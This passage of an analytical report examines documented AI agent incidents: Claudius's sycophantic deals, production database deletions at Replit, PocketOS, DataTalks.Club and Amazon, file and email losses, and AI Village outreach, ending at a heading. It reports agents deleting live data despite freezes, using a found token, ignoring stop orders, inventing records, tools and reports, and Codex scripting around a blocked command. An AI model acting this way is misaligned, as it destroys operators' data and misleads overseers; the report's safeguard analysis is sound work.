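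After the first phase, Anthropic attributed many of the agent's mistakes to scaffolding, and expected clearer prompts and easier-to-use business tools to help. It also speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic still held this view after the second phase, when it wrote that the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

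The first explanation fits several of the errors closely. An agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss, and one that has to look up delivery times will make fewer promises it can't keep. The shop's results improved as Anthropic added these tools. But over the same months, Anthropic also replaced the model twice, rewrote the prompts, opened new machines and added two more agents. It did not report testing any of these changes separately, so the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone.

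The newer model still made bad deals. In one of Andon Labs' examples, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the first model of the second phase, held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy a thousand times as much, $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent called it an incredible investment in the business. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he ended up with about $49,000 of credit without paying anything.

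Later someone asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against revenue of $40, told Andon Labs that it might go bankrupt, and asked whether it should revise the orders. The orders were cancelled. The agent had received no new tools or price information, so it could have done this calculation earlier. This is the best evidence that eagerness to please can cause a judgment failure. Andon Labs found that all six models it tried were very sycophantic, going to great lengths to satisfy users, and it saw agents give discounts after explicit instructions not to.

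Andon Labs also connects the agents' false statements with this habit. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon baskets. When an Andon Labs employee questioned it, the agent gave a name and a list of settings for the tool, which did not exist. When an employee asked another agent, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, for a safety inspection report, it noted in its reasoning that it had neither the document nor the ability to email it. It then invented a report and claimed to have sent it. Claudius's made-up payment account could have a similar cause, though a wrong guess would explain it equally well.

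Eagerness to please does not explain all of Claudius's behaviour. It did not order the Irn-Bru, though doing so would have delighted the customer and made the shop about $85. It also refused dangerous requests throughout, however much customers wanted them granted. It did give in to people who kept asking for favours, but that is a narrower weakness than a wish to please, and it doesn't explain the missed opportunities or the imaginary colleagues.

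Some of the agent's apparent eagerness to please may also have been forgetting. The Decoder mentions overlong chat histories as a possible reason why the newsroom agent didn't follow its own rules. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to think about whether a plan was feasible, helped keep it on track. This finding supports the training explanation if the goal was still in the agent's context but customers' requests had outweighed it, and the memory explanation if the goal had dropped out, like the rule in Chen's experiment, or become hard to find. A reminder would work in either case, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

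Anthropic acknowledges that it also helped when its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The newsroom trial suggests that this effect was large. While the office shops were making a steady profit, or at roughly that time, new customers who were still eager to press for deals ruined a shop that included the CEO agent from the second phase. The comparison is imperfect, because the newsroom agent could place small orders on its own and the reporters also tried the older setup. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat the autumn profits as proof that the agent had learned to refuse such requests.

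A trial in 2026 gives a little evidence about later agents. Before a conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was to buy supplies for attendees. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects, and that a forged letter on hotel notepaper did not change its decisions. The letter was an easier test than the newsroom's forged board papers, since it seems to have supported requests for prohibited goods, which Claudius had refused even in its first month. Petersson, whose company had by then moved on to running a shop and a café with agents, told the magazine that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better than the office vending machine, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

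Vendo had more trouble with ordinary orders. When dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as obtained when it hadn't got them. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived only just in time. Petersson said the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Better records and fewer simultaneous requests would probably help more here than a firmer character.

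## Databases deleted despite instructions: Replit and PocketOS

In two well-known cases, agents deleted live databases even though the operators had given written instructions that should have prevented the loss. Unlike Claudius, whose shop was emptied by customers who set out to mislead it, these agents were not being deliberately misled. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it in a chat, deleted a live database although the investor Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Both operators believed for a while that they had lost their data for good before getting it back.

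### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which the user describes what an app should do and an agent writes the code. The University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes nine days of work on a web app for a database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent were all inside Replit. The agent used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

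Lemkin posted about the project on X as he worked, and PCMag and Gizmodo quote enough of his posts to form a rough diary.

| Time | What Lemkin reported |
|---|---|
| Day 5 | Using Replit was "more addictive than any video game I've ever played". |
| A few days before the deletion | The agent had built a fake algorithm, without telling him, so that the app seemed to work. |
| Day 7 | The agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing something he had explicitly forbidden. |
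| Day 8 | The agent deleted the database during a code freeze. Lemkin posted about it on Friday 18 July. |

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a piece of software. Fortune reports that Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. Lemkin returned to the project and found the data gone. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were lost, which is consistent with Fortune's rounder figures. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked after its queries came back empty. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although the project was little more than a week old. The agent's explanation suggests that it thought something was already wrong with the database,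 but an explanation given after the event is weak evidence of an agent's reasons.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while the Alicante account credits Replit. Both may describe the same restore, since the tool was Replit's. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollback covered database changes. The agent may have lacked information about the feature, which would be a capability gap, or it may have produced a plausible answer without checking. Either way, Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage for advice about repairing it. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the answer.

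### Whether the invented records were a cover-up

Leo's Lightbulbs writes that the agent tried to hide the deletion by inventing about 4,000 user accounts. SFist (2025) also describes made-up user data as an attempted cover-up, as does the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. The OECD entry incorrectly calls the data loss permanent.

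The invented accounts were more likely a separate, earlier fault than an attempt to hide the deletion. In the posts that PCMag and Gizmodo quote, Lemkin was already complaining about fakery days before the deletion. The agent also doesn't seem to have concealed the deletion, since its answer to Lemkin, as quoted by PCMag, begins "Yes". And 4,000 fake records would have been an odd way to hide the loss of 1,206 real ones. Fortune, which spoke to Lemkin, describes the false statement about rollback but no invented people. None of these reports gives the date the 4,000 records appeared, so the order remains an inference.

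The order affects what kind of failure this was. Covering up a deletion would mean the agent had recognised the harm and was trying to avoid the consequences. An agent that fills an unfinished app with invented people is making its work look complete, much as the Andon Labs agent did when it made up a safety inspection report. That doesn't require any intention to hide a disaster, though it is still bad and should have made Lemkin cautious about the agent's later claims.

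### A freeze that existed only as words

The freeze was probably still in the agent's context, which would make the deletion a failure of judgment. Leo's Lightbulbs counts eleven explicit warnings to leave the live system alone, though a newsletter is weak evidence for that count. Compaction is less likely to lose a rule that appears eleven times than one that appears once. The agent did refer to the instruction afterwards, but Lemkin was by then asking it what had gone wrong, so it could have learned the rule from him. Nobody outside the project can rule out that the instruction was lost, because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

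Replit had no setting that let a user keep talking to its agent while preventing it from making changes. Lemkin's freeze was a message in the chat, so the agent kept the same access to the live database. Replit also did not automatically separate the database used for building and testing an app from the one that held real data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Over the following weekend, Replit began to separate development databases from production (live) ones automatically. Masad also announced better rollback, staging environments (copies of a system for trying out changes) and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. With separate databases, the agent could have made the same mistake and destroyed only test data. The planning mode would have let software enforce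 the freeze. Neither change would have stopped the agent from inventing people. According to Leo's Lightbulbs, a Replit spokesperson later attributed the trouble to "hallucinations", the usual word for false statements by a language model, which fits the claim about rollback better than the deletion.

The Stack was much less sympathetic to Lemkin. It thought "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project, and suggested that he should have read the documentation before believing the agent. That criticism is fair when applied to the recovery, but it is weaker against his complaint about the freeze. Vibe coding appeals to people because they can build things with no training in software, and people without that training can't be expected to guess that an agent which agrees to a freeze can still break it. Masad accepted the complaint, and Lemkin kept using Replit after what he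 called "mega improvements", according to SFist.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The day after the incident, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning some login detail was not what the system expected.

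The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token, which programs use like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and a single request deleted them all in nine seconds.

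When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It quoted a rule from its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane says this rule matches Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own rules for the project.

Read literally, that rule did not cover what the agent did, because git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Any sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, as the agent did afterwards when it called deleting a volume "far worse" than the rule's examples. The agent also seems to have had an instruction never to guess, which is hard to follow for an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing.

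If the agent's explanation is accurate, its mistake about the volume was a capability gap, because it didn't know the storage was live. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that people know production and staging are different even where the software treats them alike, while an agent often misunderstands the difference or is unaware of it.

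The agent's decision to go ahead was a judgment failure despite the missing fact. Its task did not mention deleting anything, and it went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the job. Even if the volume had held only test data, permanently deleting it was a drastic response to a login problem, and the agent could have asked Crane first. Crane's post contains the deletion request and the agent's later explanation but no log of the steps before the deletion, so it is unknown what the agent had read about the volume.

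### How long the outage lasted and how much came back

Many reports say the outage lasted 30 hours. One is OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another AI-generated entry, which also does not mention that Railway recovered the data. The figure comes from Crane's post, where "30+ hours" is the time that had passed when he was writing. By then PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records.

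The service was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, though Crane does not say exactly how long, and recent data was missing for longer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS got its recent data back on Sunday 26 April, after about two days without three months of records. This was the day after Crane's post and two days after the deletion, which the AI Incident Database also dates to 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, instead places the recovery one day after the incident. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery with the date 27 April, probably because of a difference in time zones.

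Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Crane agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway still had the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request also marked the customer's ordinary backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on Railway's website.

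It isn't clear why a recovery that took half an hour began two days late. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes Cooper's reply, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But later in the same post, he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. After the recovery, he wrote that Cooper had stepped in fast "the moment he found out". Cooper may have seen the first message without realizing that a customer's business had stopped, but neither man has explained the delay.

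Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware says it was recovered "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions a more recent backup, which would lack anything entered between that backup and the deletion. Crane announced the recovery without mentioning any remaining loss, so all or nearly all of the data was probably recovered, though nobody independent has checked.

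Other Railway customers may not get the same rescue. One of them, docrocket-mad, later asked for help on the company's forum after an accidental deletion, in a post titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups, though it is unclear whether that person worked for Railway. The customer responded by citing Abdelwahab's post about disaster backups.

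### Who was to blame at PocketOS

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and Cursor more than himself. His three main complaints about Railway concerned its tokens, its lack of any confirmation step and its backups.

Crane wrote that customers could not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment. Crane's token covered his entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane was apparently wrong about environments, but his point about operations holds up better, because Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token that can only change web domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but Crane presumably needed his domains in production,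 and a token limited to production might still have allowed it.

Railway already protected people who used its website from hasty deletions. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which predates the incident, describes a 48-hour grace period, an email to administrators, and a check that whoever makes a destructive change is an administrator. The agent instead sent its request straight to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands, and an old part of that interface carried out deletions at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. This amounts to an admission that the protection had been in the wrong place, even though the reply calls it a bitter irony that the agent "skipped past" the safeguards.

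Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane says this fact was buried in the manual, and that a copy kept in the same place as the original is not a backup. He is right on the second point, and the documentation should have worried anyone who read it.

Crane also accused Cursor of advertising protections that did not work, including "Destructive Guardrails" that, according to its documentation, could stop actions harmful to live systems. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no response from either. Cursor's account is therefore missing, including whether the guardrails were switched on at PocketOS and whether they were meant to catch a request to another company's API.

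Critics on social media told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That the agent found the access itself is a good reason to call its choice a bad one, but it is a weaker defence of the setup, because an agent that can read the files on a computer has, in practice, every password in those files. Crane partly accepted this, saying that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". He compared the rest of what went wrong to paying for a car's airbags and finding after a crash that there were none.

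The comparison is reasonable for the backups and the missing delay, which a small customer could hardly have fixed, but not for the token, which Crane himself had created and left in a file. He drew no general conclusion against agents, and told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI".

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported a similar event at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service customers use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an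 issue without intervention.

Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI, in a response that the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon also told Reuters that the event had affected only one service. The interruption was confined to parts of mainland China.

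The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what the agent chose to do, while Amazon described why it was able to do it. Feedbagel's *Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro caused 13-hour AWS outage in China*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it changes anything, but this time had its operator's permissions. If so, the setup was at fault, as Amazon says, but the agent's involvement would still not be a coincidence. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would first have had to decide that deleting it was a good idea. Whether a competent engineer would have decided that depends on what was wrong with the system, and Amazon's review of the incident is internal.

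Amazon has an interest in clearing a product it sells, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Amazon later held a meeting about such incidents and that engineers were linking a rise in urgent faults to job cuts, so some of the people talking to the press may have had grievances. Amazon's statements support the claims that a permission was faulty and that an AI tool was in use. The claim that Kiro decided on the deletion by itself rests on the anonymous sources. This evidence does not answer the three questions about the agent's facts, skills and choices.

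### Instructions in words and enforced permissions

The safeguards in these cases included both instructions, which work only if the model follows them, and permissions, which other software enforces regardless of the model's reasoning.

| Safeguard | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's code freeze | Words | The agent could still change the database, and deleted it. |
| PocketOS's rules on guessing and destructive commands | Words | The agent guessed, and deleted the volume. |
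| Railway's 48-hour delay | Enforced, on the website only | The agent used a route that had no delay. |
| Railway's narrower tokens | Enforced | Crane's token had the widest access available. |
| Approval of Kiro's changes by two people | Enforced, reportedly | Kiro had its operator's permissions. |

Natural-language instructions work most of the time. In Chen's experiment, no model broke a rule that was still in its context. But an agent that works all day has many chances to break one. Suppose it follows a rule on 99.9% of those occasions, and that each occasion is independent. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The figures are invented, but they show why months of good behaviour may be weak evidence that an agent won't make a mistake that does serious damage the first time it happens.

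Enforced permissions also failed, for more ordinary reasons. Someone left a route uncovered or granted too much access, and software can have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the message, then ran further commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Replit was promising its users a similar mode. The gaps in an enforced rule are usually stable, so an operator can look for them. Crane would have learned almost nothing by asking the agent whether it would ever delete a live database, but he could have discovered the problem in a minute by trying to delete an empty test volume with his domain token.

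Restricting an agent's permissions has drawbacks that written instructions do not. Lemkin's agent needed to change the database to build the app, so read-only access would have made it useless to him for most of those nine days. Requiring a person's approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them. Information Age reported that in a survey by Rubrik, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, roughly 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders said that agents required more work in manual oversight than they saved through efficiency. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything you didn't create" can also protect things for which nobody thought to set permissions, including storage volumes, mailboxes and holiday photographs, provided that the agent follows it.

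Crane's main demand was that destructive actions should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, would not meet this requirement, because an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a deletion request. A message to the operator's phone is better, unless the agent can also read the phone's messages. Railway makes a similar mistake about its newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, when it says it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". Those limits apply only to an agent that uses the connection, and the agent at PocketOS caused its damage by bypassing the safer route with a token it had found on the computer.

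Delayed deletion works even if no one knows why the agent went wrong. If Railway's API had waited 48 hours, as its website did, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on the Friday afternoon, whether the cause was a false belief or bad judgment. He would not have needed to be watching at the time. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, far too fast for a supervisor to stop it. Someone must still notice the loss before the delay ends, and a delay on deletion does not help with actions that take effect at once outside the operator's own systems, such as a payment or an email.

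## Deletions that began with a lost instruction or a false belief

The agents at Replit and PocketOS broke written rules. In three other deletions, the agent seems to have lacked a fact it needed. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files while moving them to a folder that apparently did not exist. In February 2026, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, after an instruction to wait had reportedly dropped out of its context. Later that month, Claude Code removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses in data engineering. The missing facts only partly explain these losses, especially the one at DataTalks.Club, where the agent had obtained the missing record before it deleted anything important.

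### A folder that apparently did not exist

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, described himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He was trying the agent out in a folder he had set aside for experiments, and asked it to rename that folder and move its files to another one.

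The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes how the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran the command to create the folder, assumed it had worked, and moved the files. Gupta then couldn't find the new folder, and the agent couldn't recover the files.

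Gupta's explanation depends on the Windows "move" command, which can also rename files. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command gives the file that name instead. Suppose someone wants to move three files into a folder called "recipes":

| Step | If the folder exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move bread.txt to "recipes" | The folder contains bread.txt. | The bread file is now called "recipes". |
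| Move soup.txt to "recipes" | The folder contains both files. | The soup file takes the name "recipes" and replaces the bread file. |
| Move cake.txt to "recipes" | The folder contains all three. | The cake file replaces the soup file. |

In the right-hand column, one file is left, with the cake recipe in it. With *n* files, *n* − 1 would be lost.

This may not be what happened to Gupta. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, readers pointed out that he had written that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had used AI for the analysis. One reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single missing name. Another contradicted this, claiming that Windows creates the missing folder. A third noted that the overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but none appeared in the output. According to Microsoft's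 documentation, the command also prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of prepared commands). The agent may have run its commands that way, but nobody has established this.

The agent's own account is inconclusive because the agent was guessing when it wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". It then accused itself of "gross incompetence". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and a log of the session, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* says his post on GitHub has since been deleted.

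The agent didn't check that the folder existed after trying to create it. If Gupta's explanation is right, the first move would only have renamed a file, so looking for that file before moving any others would have revealed the problem before anything was lost. The agent also had a hint that something was wrong. According to one reader of the session, the first move left the subfolders behind, which the agent had not expected, and it then tried to move those too.

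The agent also repeatedly told Gupta that it could see only the files inside its project folder. The destination was outside that folder, so the agent may have been unable to inspect it with its usual tools. This may help explain why the agent didn't check the destination, but it was also a reason not to move all the files there at once.

Such accidents can happen during routine tasks. A Cursor user reported in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* that the agent wrote a faulty script for a simple renaming job, and the files overwrote one another.

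### An instruction that did not survive a summary

Yue works at Meta Superintelligence Labs and ran OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a user's email, on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It had followed the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real one.

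By her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction and the agent "lost my original instruction". Nobody has independently confirmed this, according to CoClaw, a community archive about OpenClaw. Her explanation is plausible because the summaries that Salle and colleagues studied often left out instructions of this kind.

Inbox size matters because an agent has to read the emails into its context window. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 400. A test inbox of 100 emails uses 40,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window. An inbox of 1,000 emails needs 400,000, so the scaffold has to summarize the work at least once before the agent finishes reading. The summary might read: "Reviewing the inbox. 310 old emails identified for deletion. Next: continue with the rest." Each statement could be accurate,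 but the summary omits the instruction to wait, so the agent would have no way of knowing about it.

Yue's instruction was particularly easy to lose because it concerned something that had not happened yet. A summary of work done so far would include which emails the agent had read and which it had picked out, but it could easily leave out that Yue had not yet given permission.

But losing the words "don't action" would not have been enough to cause the deletions. Yue had also asked the agent only to *suggest* what to delete, so if the summary had kept the rest of her request, the agent's task would still have been to produce a list. If compaction was the cause, the summary probably also presented the suggestions as a plan, much as the summary in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* presented a guess about film titles as the next step.

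Yue noticed and used her phone to try to stop the agent. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept executing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

Compaction cannot explain why those messages had no effect, unless it happened again within three minutes. Some scaffolds hold a user's messages until the agent finishes its current work. If OpenClaw did this, the agent never read them, and the setup was at fault. If the messages did reach the agent, it carried on despite a clear order to stop, which would be a serious failure of judgment. The screenshot doesn't show which happened.

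Accounts also differ on how much Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, Fortune (2026) says the agent deleted her entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". Testing the agent for weeks was sensible, but she used a small inbox, which could not reveal a fault that appeared only when the context window filled up.

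In *An AI safety researcher's agent deleted her inbox*, a post for developers, Andrea argues that a better prompt is not the answer. That is right if "better" means more strongly worded, because a summary can drop a forceful request as easily as a polite one. Where the instruction is kept matters more, and a system message that the scaffold preserves is safer, as Chen found. Giving the agent mail access without permission to delete would have protected Yue's inbox even if every copy of the instruction had disappeared.

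### The record at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, manages its cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes databases, networks and other resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Its "plan" command compares the description with this file and lists the changes needed, "apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes every resource listed in the file.

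On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website for a new project. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the existing Terraform setup, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A separate setup would have had its own record, so deleting everything in it could not have affected the courses.

The events that followed come from Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* and from Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him:

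1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. He had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already carrying out the plan as he read it. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates.
2. He asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him a list first.
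3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates and proposed "terraform destroy" instead. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

The command removed the network, the servers' supporting systems and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

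Claude argued for the command on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". With the newer state file, which Claude had just replaced, "destroy" would have deleted the duplicates and left the courses alone. The older file almost certainly didn't list resources created that evening, so the command probably didn't remove the duplicates, and it was disastrous for everything else.

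Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That mistake explains the duplicates, which did little harm. But the agent already had the missing record when it destroyed the database, and it did so because it had put that record in the wrong place.

Grigorev wrote that the incident "was my fault", and he does not blame Claude. He had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he had never fully tested. In a reader discussion, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), one commenter noted that Terraform separates "plan" from "apply" so that someone can check the plan first. Grigorev had given up that check, although he teaches Terraform. But he told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production record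 into the working folder and then run "destroy". So the agent also made an error, though Grigorev was responsible for letting the error reach the database.

As at PocketOS, the backups disappeared with the database, but the hosting company turned out to have a hidden copy. Amazon restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, and the upgrade added about 10% to his cloud bill.

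### Whether the agents should have checked

A check can be worthwhile even when nothing seems wrong. If a check would reveal a false assumption, it is worth making whenever the probability that the assumption is false, multiplied by the time lost by acting on it, is greater than the time the check takes. For example, if listing a folder takes two seconds and losing its contents would mean redoing ten hours of work (36,000 seconds), the check is worth making when the chance that the folder is missing is greater than one in 18,000.

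The best argument for treating the failure to check as a judgment failure is that, to know it should check, an agent only has to recognise that the next step could destroy something and that checking takes little effort. It doesn't have to notice that it is missing a particular fact.

But recognising which assumptions to check takes skill. "Move" sounds much safer than "delete", and an agent that doesn't know how the command treats a missing folder will assume that almost nothing can be lost. A long job also involves hundreds of assumptions, most of them true. Checking them all would take time and fill the context window, and a full context window may have caused the trouble in Yue's case. The training result from HiL-Bench suggests that models may be able to learn this skill.

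A person's track record helps show whether a mistake came from a missing skill or from carelessness. One bad evening isn't enough to conclude that Grigorev can't read a Terraform plan. Agents have some track record too. In the discussion of Gupta's case, a programmer posted part of a session in which Claude deleted an entire file while trying to remove one unused function. Only then did it notice the error, write "Oops! I made a mistake" and restore the file. The programmer thought the command Claude used to restore it was technically the wrong one, and had worked only because he had made the agent save its changes after every step.

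A better test would repeat the situation many times, with and without a reminder to confirm that the destination exists. If the reminder made no difference, the agent probably can't check. If the agent checked reliably with the reminder but rarely without it, it can check but doesn't recognise when to. Whether to call that poor judgment or a missing skill is partly a matter of definition, so it helps to look at the signs each agent had.

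If Yue's explanation is correct, her agent's first deletions are the most excusable, because a summary that omits her instruction gives no hint that anything is missing. The subfolders left behind were a weak hint to Gupta's agent that something was wrong, and it may have lacked the information that moving files could destroy them. Leaving aside Yue's messages telling her agent to stop, both cases look more like capability gaps than judgment failures.

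The deletion at DataTalks.Club was mainly a failure of judgment. Claude had been told to delete only the duplicates. Earlier that evening, when Grigorev asked why Terraform was creating so many resources, Claude correctly explained that Terraform had no record of the existing ones, so it understood what the state file did. It then replaced that file itself. A preview of the deletion would have listed the live database. Grigorev has not published a full transcript, and Claude may have lost track of some of this during the cleanup, but nothing in his account suggests that it didn't know enough to see the danger.

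Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs it himself, and he has turned on deletion protection and keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it works. He is less confident in blocking particular commands. He told Rootly he had seen a post in which OpenAI's Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He thinks a larger team should completely separate its test and live systems, but he has kept his own in one Amazon account because he works alone. He said his remaining problem was that he was probably still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

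## Unrequested emails from the AI Village

Gupta, Yue and Grigorev had each chosen to use the agent that deleted their data. In late 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village began emailing outsiders, meaning people affected by an agent who neither run it nor agreed to deal with it. The agents sent false claims about their projects to charities and game journalists. Over Christmas, they sent thank-you notes to well-known programmers, some of whom complained.

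Sage, a US non-profit, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer with internet access, a Google account that includes Gmail, and a place in a shared group chat. Sage usually sets a new goal on Monday and sends one to four messages of guidance during the week. Anyone can watch, and viewers could also post in the chat until August 2025, when Sage closed it to them to see what the agents would do by themselves. About every 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session with those notes, which are included in every prompt it receives.

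### A refusal that became an endorsement

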